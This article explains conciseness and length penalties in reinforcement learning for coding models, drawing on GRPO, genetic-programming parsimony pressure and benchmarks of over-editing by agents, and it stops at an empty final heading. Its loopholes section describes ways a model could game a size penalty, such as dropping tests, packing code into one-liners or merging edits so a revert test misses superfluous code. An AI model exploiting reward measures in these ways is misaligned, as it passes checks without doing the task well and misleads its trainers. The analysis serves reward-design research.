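# Length and conciseness penalties against over-engineering in reinforcement learning for code

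## What is a conciseness penalty, and what makes it a regulariser?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a numerical score called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. For models that write code, the score usually comes from running the code and checking the results with tests. A conciseness penalty lowers the reward as some measure of the program's size grows, such as its number of lines. If the measure is a plain count of lines, characters or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), the penalty is called a length penalty. Developers add these penalties because tests check only what a program does, and a program of almost any length can behave correctly.

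*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a Python function with an off-by-one error that a one-line change fixes. GPT-5.4 instead deleted five lines and added 60, which validate the input, convert data types, mask missing values and resample a curve. Both fixes pass all five of the task's tests, so a reward based only on the tests is the same for both.

### How tests become a training signal

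The correctness reward is the part of the reward that depends on whether the code builds and passes its tests. In the simplest version, it is 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers and recommends test execution as the main reward wherever tests can run, with similarity to a reference solution and readability as supporting signals.

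Earlier evaluations often compared a model's program with a reference solution, word by word or nearly so. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) objected that such comparisons cannot cope with the huge number of different programs that behave identically. It argued for using tests to judge programs that a model writes from a plain-language description, as researchers had already begun to do in code translation. Tests were meant to accept all of these equivalent programs, but the problem is that the 60-line rewrite then passes as well as the one-line fix.

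The same paper popularised the usual way of reporting results. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt passes all tests, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. To get a steady estimate, Chen and colleagues draw n attempts at a problem, count the c attempts that pass, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

which they then average over all problems. With ten attempts of which three pass, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The gap between the two figures can be wide. Codex, the OpenAI model that the paper introduced, solved 28.8% of 164 problems with a single attempt at each and 70.2% with 100 attempts. Neither figure contains any information about size.

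To turn rewards into training, many researchers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each task the model produces a group of rollouts, which are complete attempts sampled separately from the same model. (The DeepSeek team sampled 64 per question.) The algorithm then computes an advantage for each rollout:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

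Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the group. Training raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises it for drifting from a reference copy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as "the relative value of a completion to its peers from that prompt".

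Suppose a group of four rollouts contains the one-line fix, the 60-line rewrite and two repairs that fail. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out a pass-or-fail reward, which would give them 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the fix and the rewrite each get an advantage of +1 and the failures each get −1. Basic GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, so the superfluous validation in the rewrite gets as much credit as the line that repairs the bug. If all four rollouts pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the task, however much the repairs differ in size.

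A penalty on size breaks these ties only among the solutions that the model samples, so if no rollout in the group is short, training has no short solution to favour. Evidence from mathematics suggests that this limit is real. The DeepSeek team found that reinforcement learning improved their 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy under majority voting but left its pass@k unchanged, and concluded that training had mostly made right answers more frequent among those the model could already produce. If code behaves the same way, a conciseness penalty can make a model's existing short solutions more common but is unlikely to teach it a simpler design that it never tries.

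### What there is to penalise

Over-engineering is code with more structure, checks, options or abstractions than the task requires. Over-editing is a working change that alters more of the existing code than the task requires. The 60-line rewrite is both, but they can occur separately. A model that renames every variable while correctly fixing a bug over-edits without adding any structure. A model that writes a new program can over-engineer it but has no existing code to over-edit.

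Verbosity means using more text than the content needs, such as a comment that restates the line below it or ten near-identical statements where a loop would do. Verbose code can be easy to follow. Over-engineering can also occur in terse code, as when a programmer wraps a single addition in a compact but pointless class hierarchy. People also use "verbosity" for the prose a model writes while it reasons, which may never appear in the program.

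All of these definitions depend on what the task "requires", which is partly a matter of judgement. A developer who expects messy data might want the code that masks missing values. Zhu and colleagues accept that such additions can be reasonable in open-ended programming. They object to them in repairs to a program that was already nearly right, where a reviewer has to read and check every added line.

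Trainers cannot penalise over-engineering directly, so they have to penalise something they can count. They commonly use one of five quantities, each of which can fall without the code getting simpler.

| Quantity | What one counts | How it can fall without simpler code |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | The text a model writes to work out its answer | The model thinks for less time, then writes the same 60 lines |
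| Tokens in a whole agent run | Everything the model writes over a task of many steps, including commands and calls to tools | The model searches fewer files or runs fewer tests |
| Length of the program | Lines, characters or tokens of the finished code | The model shortens names, drops comments and packs more into each line |
| Size of the edit | The difference between the old code and the new | The model squeezes a needless condition into a few tokens, or leaves a bad structure alone |
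| Structural complexity | Branches, loops and nesting | The model writes long, flat, repetitive code |

Reasoning tokens are part of the text around the code, as are most of the tokens in an agent run, although those also include the edits themselves. The other three quantities are properties of the code. A paper that reports "40% shorter outputs" may therefore have measured only the model's reasoning and not its programs.

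Edit size and structural complexity need exact definitions before anyone can penalise them. For edits, Zhu and colleagues use the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. They count in tokens and divide by the length of the longer program. Writing C for the broken program, G for the known smallest repair, M for the model's repair and d for the normalised distance, they define

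$$E(M) = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

as the excess edit distance. Take a broken function of 100 tokens that a single-token change would repair, so that d(G, C) is 0.01. A model that turns it into a 400-token function by way of 320 token edits has a d(M, C) of 320/400, or 0.80, and an excess of 0.79. A value of zero means that the model changed as much as the smallest known repair does. The measure needs that smallest repair as a yardstick. Zhu and colleagues have one because they planted the bugs themselves; for most real tasks nobody knows the minimum.

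The structural measure is how much cognitive complexity the model's repair adds beyond the smallest repair. Cognitive complexity is a score for how hard code is to follow, and it rises with branches and nesting. The two measures cover different faults, since a patch of a few tokens can still add a branch that a reader must work through.

### Brevity as the goal and brevity as a regulariser

Code golf is a recreational programming contest in which the program with the fewest characters wins, provided it produces the right output. Players therefore use one-letter names, exploit oddities of the language and leave out any check that the contest's inputs will not trigger. Hardly anyone would want to maintain the result. A reward in which brevity was the main term would push a coding model toward similar code, and if that term were large enough, short programs that fail would score higher than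 longer ones that work.

A regulariser is a secondary term used to choose among solutions that already satisfy the main objective. The word comes from statistics, where researchers add a penalty for complexity to a measure of fit so that the simpler of two equally good explanations scores better. For the off-by-one bug, a penalty that works as a regulariser ranks the one-line fix above the 60-line rewrite, and both above every repair that fails. Whether a given penalty does this depends on its size relative to the correctness reward.

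Under GRPO, even a small penalty can have a large effect, because the algorithm computes advantages from reward differences within a group and divides them by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the penalty leaves a one-line fix with a reward of 1.00 and a rewrite with 0.99. In a group with two failures at 0, their advantages are about 1.01 and 0.99, so brevity hardly matters. In a group that contains only those two repairs, the mean is 0.995, the standard deviation is 0.005, and the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for a pass and a failure. On tasks that the model always solves, a term that looks negligible in the reward can therefore supply the entire training signal, and training comes to resemble code golf.

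### Parsimony pressure and the first length terms

Researchers worried about programs growing for no benefit long before language models existed. Genetic programming evolves a population of candidate programs, usually represented as trees. It scores each one for fitness and builds the next generation by altering and recombining the better ones. In the early 1990s, researchers noticed that after a while the trees grew much larger while their fitness stayed much the same. They called this bloat. It can arise from code that never runs. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) gives the example of a large block inside an "if" statement whose condition is always false. Mutations in the block don't change what the program does, so the block can persist and grow without reducing the program's fitness.

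The standard remedy was parsimony pressure, a deduction from fitness for size. Zhang and Mühlenbein (1995), in *Balancing accuracy and parsimony in genetic programming*, observed that evolved programs could grow too big without generalising any better, and proposed fitness functions with one term for error and another for complexity. They also adjusted the weight of the complexity term automatically during the run. The most common form is simpler. It replaces the fitness f(x) of a program x with

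$$f(x) - c \cdot \ell(x)$$

where ℓ(x) is the program's size and c is a constant, the parsimony coefficient.

The penalty's effect depends on c, the amount deducted per added line, as the two repairs show. Suppose an attempt that adds ℓ lines scores 1 − cℓ if it passes and −cℓ if it fails. At c = 0.01 the one-line fix scores 0.99, the rewrite scores 0.40, and a failed attempt that adds nothing scores 0, which is the desired order. At c = 0.02 the rewrite drops to −0.20, below the attempt that did nothing. The rewrite falls below that attempt once c exceeds 1/60, and for a task that needs 200 lines the threshold would be 1/200. Practitioners of genetic programming encountered both errors. When c was too small, programs continued to bloat, and when it was too large, the population collapsed into tiny programs that solved nothing.

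*Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure* (Luke and Panait, 2002) removes the coefficient and prefers the smaller of two programs only when their fitness is equal, or equal in rank. Brevity here acts purely as a regulariser, because no reduction in size can make up for a loss of fitness. In two experiments, the method reduced tree size while keeping fitness good, especially when combined with a cap on tree depth.

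Even a pure tie-breaker, which favours the shorter program only when two are equally good, can do harm. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (2018) constructs a problem on which the search depends on random drift among equally fit programs, including larger ones. Preferring the smaller program suppresses this drift and makes the search worse. The problem is artificial, and the result concerns evolutionary search rather than neural network training.

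Genetic programmers wanted small programs partly to avoid overfitting. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) derives a limit on how much worse a formula fitted to one set of data can do on new data. One part of the limit grows with the logarithm of the number of tree structures that the size budget permits. Allowing larger trees adds structures to choose from, which makes it more likely that one fits the data by luck. A test suite is also a limited sample of the desired behaviour, so a similar argument might apply to code that passes only a few tests. The mathematics does not cover language models, and the usual argument for brevity in their code is that shorter code takes less time to read.

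Length terms reached language models that write code by way of search. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Planning with Large Language Models for Code Generation*, attached a planner to an existing model. The planner explores different continuations of a partial program, lets the model complete them, runs the results on public test cases and returns the program with the highest reward. Normally that reward is p, the share of tests passed. To get shorter programs, Zhang and colleagues changed it to

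$$p + 0.1 \cdot e^{-\ell/20}$$

with ℓ the length in characters. This is a bonus for brevity where parsimony pressure makes a deduction for size, and unlike the deduction it has a ceiling. It can never exceed 0.1, so a program that passes over ten percentage points fewer tests than another cannot overtake it by being short.

In the paper's worked example, the task is to count the changes needed to turn a string into a palindrome. The default planner returned a 187-character program that included a comment and the same counting loop written twice. The planner with the length term returned a 78-character program, and both programs passed every test. The bonus at 78 characters is about 0.002, which was evidently enough to decide between programs that otherwise scored the same. On average, the term cut length from 248 to 191 characters, or 23%, while the pass rate fell from 23.14% to 22.82%.

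Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding comments, but found that a plain bonus per comment line would lead the planner to pad its code with repeated, meaningless comments. They capped the bonus and kept the length term in the reward to limit the padding.

The length term guided the planner's search but did not change the weights of the underlying models, which were versions of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Without the planner, these models would write no more concisely than before.

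## How much do coding models over-engineer, and does length measure it?

Coding models often write more code than a task needs, but estimates of how much more depend heavily on the task and the measure. When models fix small, isolated bugs, the excess is large and edit length measures it well. In real repositories, agents' patches are more than twice as long as developers', but most of the extra edits are tests and documentation. Length in these repositories is a poor indicator of which code a developer would have left out.

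### Small repairs with a known minimum

Zhu and colleagues, who supplied the off-by-one example, built their benchmark from 400 Python problems in BigCodeBench, a public collection of programming tasks with reference solutions and tests. They made one or two small changes to each reference solution, such as replacing "<" with "<=" or shifting a list index by one, and kept the broken version only if it failed the tests. Undoing the changes is therefore a repair known to work. Half of these repairs change a single token, and none changes more than two lines, in functions that average about ten lines.

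Each model received the broken function, a description of what it should do and the request "Fix and complete my function." Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the repairs that passed had an average excess edit distance of 0.195. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 91.8% of the functions at the first attempt, with an excess edit distance of 0.07 and an added cognitive complexity of 0.08 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 repaired 80.8%, with an excess edit distance of 0.30 and an added complexity of 0.79 points. The distances are fractions of program length. If a model only adds code to a function of 110 tokens, the benchmark's average, an excess of 0.07 means about nine unnecessary tokens and an excess of 0.30 means about 50.

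Over-editing does not seem to result from weak coding ability or hard bugs. Models fixed 87% of the bugs in slice bounds (the start and end points of a section of a list), but these easy fixes had an excess of 0.35, the largest of any bug type that Zhu and colleagues list. Larger models did not reliably edit less, either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. The wording of the request probably accounts for some of the excess, since the word "complete" invites additions. A clause asking the model to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess by a third.

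Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the superfluous code in the 530 passing repairs from five frontier models that had an excess of at least 0.5. A repair could receive several labels. The most common was defensive generalisation (64.2%), meaning broad validation, checks or fallbacks that the task does not call for. Data-flow rewrites, in which the model solves the whole problem again instead of patching the existing solution, appeared in 63.2% of the repairs, and 23.6% added features such as richer plots.

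A further 34.7% changed the function's return value or side effects. In one case, the original function wrote processor measurements as one record per line, and GPT-5.5's repair collected them into a single JSON array. The tests still passed, but any program that reads the file line by line would break. Such changes are more serious than clutter, but their labels are also the least reliable. When five models labelled the same 500 repairs, they agreed only moderately on this category. GPT-5.5 also labelled some of its own repairs. Excluding those lowers the share of defensive generalisation to 53.0% and raises that of data-flow rewrites to 69.7%, so the ranking of the two largest categories depends on which models are included.

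Zhu and colleagues checked the measures against human judgement. Three developers with five to ten years of experience each compared 100 pairs of passing repairs to the same broken program, without knowing which models had written them. In pairs with a clear majority, most of the developers found the repair with the smaller excess edit distance easier to review 94.8% of the time and more faithful to the original 96.9% of the time. Added cognitive complexity agreed with them less often, in 72.7% and 69.2% of pairs respectively. The developers were acquaintances of the researchers and the sample is small, but agreement this high is unlikely to be due to chance.

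A repair with a large excess edit distance can still be valid. In a separate check of 100 passing repairs with a high excess, one annotator found unnecessary edits in 79, judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes, and marked four as unclear. A penalty on excess edit distance would therefore sometimes punish a model for a reasonable solution that differs from the planned one.

### Programs that agents extend themselves

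A few superfluous lines in a ten-line function matter little if nobody builds on them. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests agents on programs they must repeatedly extend. It has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages in total, and at each stage after a problem's first, the agent builds on its own earlier code. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for exact text, then adds other languages, then adds patterns that match the structure of code. The specifications fix only the program's outward behaviour, so the agent chooses the design it will later have to extend.

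The benchmark tracks two quantities, both between 0 and 1. Verbosity is the fraction of the code that is duplicated or matches wasteful patterns that automatic rules can flag. Structural erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in a few heavily branching functions. It is based on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. Erosion is near 0 when the program's branches are spread over many small functions, and near 1 when one very large function contains them all.

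Across 15 agents, erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity of at least ten went from 3.6 to 23.7. Some of that growth is natural, since the programs had more to do at each stage, but the details suggest that not all of it is. In a problem called "forge", Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The first version used Python's standard argument parser. The last one replaced it with a hand-written loop in which each of seven options had two near-identical branches, one for each way of typing the option, even though the standard parser already accepts both.

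This code is excessive, but it is hardly over-engineered in the usual sense of needless abstraction. It has too little structure, and one small helper function would have removed most of the repetition. *SlopCodeBench* mostly documents sprawling code like this, while Zhu and colleagues mostly document code that guards against cases that will not occur. A length penalty would discourage both, but a penalty on the number of functions or classes would make the sprawl worse.

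In the benchmark's own comparison, 473 open-source Python repositories averaged 0.19 for verbosity and 0.34 for erosion, against 0.44 and 0.68 for the agents. Only 18 of the 473 were more verbose than the average agent program. Per step, the agents' code also grew verbose about seven times as fast and eroded about five times as fast. This comparison of speeds is weaker than the comparison of averages because an agent's step is a new set of requirements, while a human project's step is a single commit, which may change only a few lines.

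Instructions improved the code's initial quality more than they slowed its deterioration. With a prompt that listed verbose and over-engineered patterns to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but the share of stages it passed fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the three models tested with this prompt, the share of stages passed fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and for two of them the code still deteriorated from stage to stage.

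The number of lines predicted trouble in the agent's next stage better than erosion did. Its correlation with the cost of that stage was 0.50, against 0.17 for erosion, and its correlation with the pass rate was −0.21, against −0.02 for erosion. Mechanical effects are probably part of the reason, since reading every line adds to the cost whether or not the line is needed, and harder problems produce both longer programs and more failures. The correlations therefore show that long programs are expensive to extend, but not that unnecessary code is the cause.

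Agents also add unnecessary code by duplicating what they have already written. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) introduces RepoReuse, a benchmark in which agents implement a series of requirements in real repositories. The agents found nearly all of the relevant code they had written earlier, but their reuse rate fell from 83.9% to 69.1%. Developers must then apply each later bug fix to every copy. Patch size does not distinguish duplicates from new code, because a duplicate ten-line function adds as many lines as a ten-line function the project lacked.

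### Reverting each block of a patch

Larger patches are not proof of over-editing, since the extra lines might be doing something useful. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, tested this by removing them. They took 7,660 successful patches that 18 models had produced with GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs from the command line. They split each patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. A block is needed if the tests fail without it. Each patch then gets a score, which they call necessity precision:

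$$NP_{\text{code}} = \frac{\text{needed code blocks}}{\text{all code blocks}}$$

Goel and colleagues give the example of a date parser that crashes on empty text when it should return nothing. An agent's patch contains four blocks: the fix, a check on the input's type, a debug logging line and a renamed variable. Only removing the fix makes the test fail, so one block in four is needed and the score is 0.25. They graded developers' patches for the same tasks in the same way, which matters because developers also write code that no test exercises.

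Most of the patches (6,728) come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on real issues in Python projects. The median model there changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. This ratio overstates over-editing because the developer's figure excludes tests, which SWE-bench stores separately. Without test files, the ratio falls to 1.09, and for code alone it is 0.86. Of the extra edits (test edits and unneeded blocks), 61% were tests, 13% documentation, 5% comments or formatting, and 21% code.

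The tests that agents add are useful for catching bugs. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code of 271 tasks. The agents' added tests caught 68.1% of the bugs, the existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%, and the benchmark's own tests caught 77.1%. About 5% of the bugs were caught only by tests that the agents had added or strengthened.

On average, 11.3% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 13.6% for developers. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than developers, four showed no clear difference, and three versions of Google's Gemini Flash left more. Many patches have only one code block, which is always needed because undoing it brings back the original bug. These patches lower the averages. In patches with two or more code blocks, around a quarter of the blocks were unneeded, whether agents or developers wrote them.

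"Unneeded" here means only that the task's tests still pass without the block. Goel and colleagues had a language model write small programs that call the changed code, and compared the results with and without each unneeded block. Of the agents' unneeded blocks, 89% changed behaviour, for example by raising an error on inputs that the tests did not include. The rest, such as duplicate checks, had no effect on behaviour. A reviewer cannot safely skim code that changes behaviour, but it may be a real part of the fix that the tests don't cover.

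Goel and colleagues separated these cases with a stricter check, which counts an untested block as needed if it changes behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch. About 36% of the agents' untested blocks passed. The comparison then reversed, as the table shows, with 12 models doing worse than developers and none doing better.

| When a code block counts as needed | Developers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
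| SWE-bench Verified: the tests fail without it | 86.4% | 88.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: the tests fail without it, or it changes behaviour as the developer's patch does | 97.0% | 92.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified: the tests fail without it, or it changes behaviour at all | 97.0% | 97.8% |
| DeepSWE: the tests fail without it | 78.5% | 79.7% |

The reversal is somewhat suspect because the stricter check uses the developer's patch as the standard for judging both sides. A developer's block that changes behaviour therefore always passes, while an agent's passes only if the agent made the same choice. When Goel and colleagues counted every change in behaviour as needed, for both sides, agents came out slightly ahead again. Still, 45% of the agents' untested blocks made a change that the developer's patch lacks, and these are good candidates for real excess. Agents seem to write about as much untested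 code as developers, but more of theirs seems to do something the developer did not want or did not think of.

The second set of tasks, DeepSWE, consists of 113 longer jobs in five programming languages, most of which ask for new features. Code made up 58% of the extra edits there and tests only 26%, so the extra edits were not mostly tests in this larger work. Agents and developers again had similar scores. Models that solved more DeepSWE tasks tended to leave more unneeded code, with a rank correlation of −0.59 between success and necessity precision. This relation remained after adjusting for which tasks each model had solved, but there was no such relation on SWE-bench Verified. The DeepSWE scores are based only on the tasks' tests, so some of the apparent excess could be useful behaviour that the tests don't cover.

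Models of similar ability can differ widely in how much unneeded code they write. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of SWE-bench Verified, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23. This suggests that developers can reduce a model's excess code without lowering its test success, at least on tasks of this size.

Agents write most of their unneeded code as part of the solution. Goel and colleagues traced 3,987 unneeded code blocks to the steps that produced them and found that agents wrote 83% while writing what they presented as the solution and another 11% in later revisions. Only 154 blocks came from steps spent exploring, reproducing the bug or testing a hunch, so a tool that deletes debugging leftovers would find little to remove. The finding fits the defensive checks and rewrites that Zhu and colleagues describe, which a model also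 writes as part of the repair, and it is a reason to look to training for a remedy.

### Why size works on small repairs and fails on whole patches

Goel and colleagues also tested whether size can identify superfluous code. As a stand-in for human judgement, they counted a block as superfluous if it lay outside every function the developer changed, since the developer evidently managed without it. They scored each signal by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen outside block above a randomly chosen inside one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing. The revert test scored 0.718 and block size scored 0.478. Measures of the whole patch did slightly better than block size. A patch's edit distance correlated at 0.21 with the share of its code outside the developer's functions, compared with 0.40 for the share of lines that the revert test marked as unneeded.

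What each study compared can explain why agreement was 94.8% on small repairs but near chance in the other study. The size of any change is R + E, where R is the amount the task requires and E is the excess. In the repairs of Zhu and colleagues, R is one or two tokens for over 90% of the tasks, and the developers always compared two repairs of the same program, so any difference in size was almost entirely a difference in excess. Goel and colleagues compared blocks from thousands of patches for hundreds of tasks, where R varies from a single line to a whole new function. An unneeded guard may take only two lines, so a necessary function of 40 lines looks worse than the guard when judged by length.

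The studies also counted different things. Zhu and colleagues strip out comments and formatting and look at a single function, so their count excludes tests and documentation. Whether code lies outside the functions the developer changed is only a rough measure of whether it is unnecessary, because an agent can write unnecessary code inside those functions or fix the bug properly elsewhere. Fewer than half of the blocks that the revert test flagged were outside those functions. Goel and colleagues have not yet collected labels from human reviewers, so the revert test has no result to compare with the 94.8%.

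In training, GRPO compares rollouts of the same task, which share the same minimum requirement, so a difference in length between two passing rollouts is better evidence of excess than a difference between two tasks. This supports using length penalties, provided that they count the right text. If one rollout includes tests and another does not, a count over the whole patch will favour the one without.

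### Loopholes and blind spots

Every measure so far counts some good code as excess and misses some bad code. These errors matter more when the measure is part of a reward, because a model can exploit them to lower its penalty.

The crudest measure counts every line in the patch. Its main danger is that the easiest way to shorten a typical agent's patch is to leave out the tests, which caught two thirds of the planted bugs. Leaving out comments and documentation is nearly as easy. Counting only source code and ignoring comments removes both incentives, although a model could then pad its code with pointless comments without penalty.

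When length is counted in lines, a model can also lower the count by writing dense one-liners. Zhu and colleagues instead count tokens, so that line breaks and the length of names make no difference, but a model can still save tokens by nesting one expression inside another instead of naming the intermediate result. For small repairs, the choice of unit may matter little. Zhu and colleagues recalculated the excess for 1,123 correct repairs by counting lines and by comparing syntax trees, and both versions had a rank correlation of about 0.91 with the token version. The measures agreed this closely even though the repairs came from models trained to make small edits. It is unknown whether they would also agree for whole programs.

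Similarity scores, which researchers already use to compare generated code with a reference, can mismeasure the size of a change when used instead of edit distance. CodeBLEU, for example, gives higher scores to code with long stretches of matching text. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini fixed a bug with a small patch but renamed some variables, while GPT-4.1 rewrote entire statements. CodeBLEU scored the rewrite as the smaller change because each variable o4-mini renamed had broken up a stretch of matching text.

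Short code can also have more branches. Qwen 3.6 Plus made larger edits with its reasoning turned up than without reasoning (an excess of 0.145 against 0.106), but it added far less cognitive complexity (0.05 points against 0.61). Penalizing edit size would therefore favor the version without reasoning, while penalizing complexity would favor the other. Complexity scores don't count renamed variables or reworked data, which may be why they agreed less well with the human reviewers.

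Rewarding low structural erosion would be risky. The metric treats complexity as a problem only when it is concentrated in large functions, so a model could improve its score by splitting a function with 20 branches into several small ones. Sometimes that is good design, but all the branches remain, and a reader now has to follow them through a chain of helpers, which is close to what people mean by over-engineering. Verbosity has a milder version of the same problem. *SlopCodeBench* gives single-use variables as one example of verbose code, but programmers often introduce them to give a complicated expression a readable name.

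The revert test comes closest to measuring whether code is necessary, but its result depends on how the changes fall into blocks. If a model rewrites a whole function in one continuous stretch, the rewrite is a single block, and undoing it restores the bug, so the test counts all of it as needed, including every superfluous check. An entire new file also counts as one block. The test can also miss an unneeded helper function, since removing only the helper leaves behind a call to it, which breaks the program. The revert test therefore tends to miss the data-flow rewrites that edit distance detects easily, which is another reason why Goel and colleagues find less excess than Zhu and colleagues do. Used in a reward, it would encourage a model to merge separate changes into one block. It also takes a lot of compute, because the tests must run once for every block, and it counts any code the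 tests do not cover as unnecessary. When Goel and colleagues used agents' own tests to prune patches automatically, some needed code was removed too.

For training, it may make sense to combine a size measure that covers only source code with a complexity check, since their errors differ. This is not guaranteed to work better, because each added term brings another loophole and another weight to set.

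### What excess code costs

Superfluous code matters partly because it can affect whoever works on the program next. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) measured its effect on coding agents in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*. The study comes from SonarSource, which sells code-quality tools and so has an interest in the answer, but its design is careful. They prepared six pairs of repositories. Both repositories in a pair have the same architecture, dependencies and outward behaviour, but one breaks more of the rules that automatic code checkers apply and has higher cognitive complexity. They made some pairs by degrading a clean repository and others by cleaning up a messy one, so that neither process alone could produce the result.

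Anthropic's agent Claude Code then attempted 33 tasks in these repositories, in 660 trials. Its pass rate was the same on clean and messy code, but on clean code it used 7 to 8% fewer tokens and revisited files 34% less often. This suggests that it had to search more when the code was messy.

Cleaner code brings a modest saving, but it is not always shorter. Trivedi and Schmitt varied rule violations and complexity, so their result supports a penalty on complexity more directly than a penalty on length. The amount of mess in their messy repositories was also fixed, while in *SlopCodeBench* the agents' own code kept deteriorating from one stage to the next. The harm over a long project could therefore be larger than measurements on a single task suggest.

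Excess code is probably a bigger problem for the people who review it than for token use. The developers in the study by Zhu and colleagues almost always found the smaller repair easier to review. An 8% saving in tokens would not justify a penalty that made models noticeably less likely to solve the task, so the case for penalising excess code rests mainly on saving reviewers' time. But nobody in these studies timed reviewers or counted the bugs they missed in longer patches.

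## Does training on test results alone make code longer?

Training on test results alone can make a model change far more code than a repair needs. The direct evidence is about the size of edits to short programs. It is unknown whether the same training makes whole programs longer, because most research on length in reinforcement learning counts the tokens in entire responses, which are mostly reasoning, usually about mathematics.

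### Why a reward that ignores size can favour large edits

A reward based only on test results doesn't penalize extra code, but that alone need not make code longer. Edits grow during training only if larger edits pass the tests more often than smaller ones.

Training on test results alone could plausibly make code longer for two reasons. A model that cannot find a bug can replace the whole function with a new one written from the task description, which removes the bug wherever it was. A model that isn't shown the test inputs can also add checks for many possible inputs. These checks may turn a failure into a pass, and adding one that no test triggers doesn't lower the reward.

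Training on test results alone can favour larger changes to code even if they pass only modestly more often. Suppose a model attempts a repair eight times under GRPO. Two of its four local edits pass, as do three of its four complete rewrites. Each pass then has an advantage of about 0.77 and each failure about −1.29, so the local edits average −0.26 and the rewrites +0.26. Training makes rewriting more likely, although the reward contains no term for size. If local edits had passed more often, training would have favoured them instead, so the effect depends on the model and the tasks.

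### Repairs trained on correctness alone

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, trained two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to repair programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. They took about 3,000 tasks in each language and had the model insert bugs into the correct solutions, which gave more than 10,000 broken programs per language. Each prompt contained the task description and a broken program, and the model had to output the whole repaired program. One set of runs used GRPO with a reward only for correctness.

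Ke and colleagues measured edit cost, the number of lines inserted, deleted or replaced divided by the number of lines in the broken program. They removed comments and formatting first. As training went on, the models repaired more programs, but the edit cost rose above 0.6.

They then tested the models on 164 Python functions and 352 Verilog programs, and counted "small repairs", meaning attempts that passed with an edit no larger than the reference repair. The last column of the table shows small repairs as a share of all passing attempts.

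| Model and language | Attempts that pass, before → after training | Attempts that are small repairs | Small repairs as a share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 53.78% → 80.52% | 33.72% → 34.27% | 63% → 43% |
| 7B, Python | 86.28% → 89.82% | 60.67% → 47.44% | 70% → 53% |
| 3B, Verilog | 45.91% → 47.90% | 34.08% → 18.55% | 74% → 39% |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.36% → 68.37% | 36.70% → 8.49% | 64% → 12% |

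A trained model might make larger edits only because it now fixes programs it used to fail on. That could explain the 3B model's results in Python, where small repairs held steady and nearly all of the new passes came from larger edits. It cannot explain the results in the other three rows, where small repairs became less common even though more attempts passed.

Training also made the 7B model much less likely to produce small repairs in Verilog. Ten attempts would include at least one small repair for only 10% of the programs, down from 54% before training. A conciseness penalty can only favour solutions that the model still samples, so applying one during this kind of training is probably better than adding it at the end.

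The tendency to rewrite code carried over to a language outside the training data. When Ke and colleagues trained a model on Python and tested it on Verilog, small repairs fell from 36.38% of attempts to 10.88%, and the pass rate fell from 57.12% to 48.81%. The larger edits did not help, which suggests that the model had learned to rewrite whether or not the bug required it.

Ke and colleagues think the models make sweeping changes to "hit" a correct solution instead of locating the bug. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not test it separately. They also found that a penalty on edit cost reversed the decline in small repairs, so whether reinforcement learning produces large edits depends at least partly on the reward.

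The set-up probably encouraged rewriting more than usual, because the programs were short, the prompt described the whole task, and the model had to write out the full program anyway. An agent in a large repository cannot regenerate the project from a description, so training on test results may make its edits grow less, or grow in different ways.

A large edit can also leave a program shorter, so the rise in edit cost doesn't show that the programs grew. In one of the paper's examples, a 20-line function should round halves away from zero but rounds them the wrong way, and changing two lines fixes it. The model trained on correctness alone replaced the whole function with a ten-line version that rounds positive halves correctly but still turns −14.5 into −14 instead of −15.

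### The length bias in GRPO's loss

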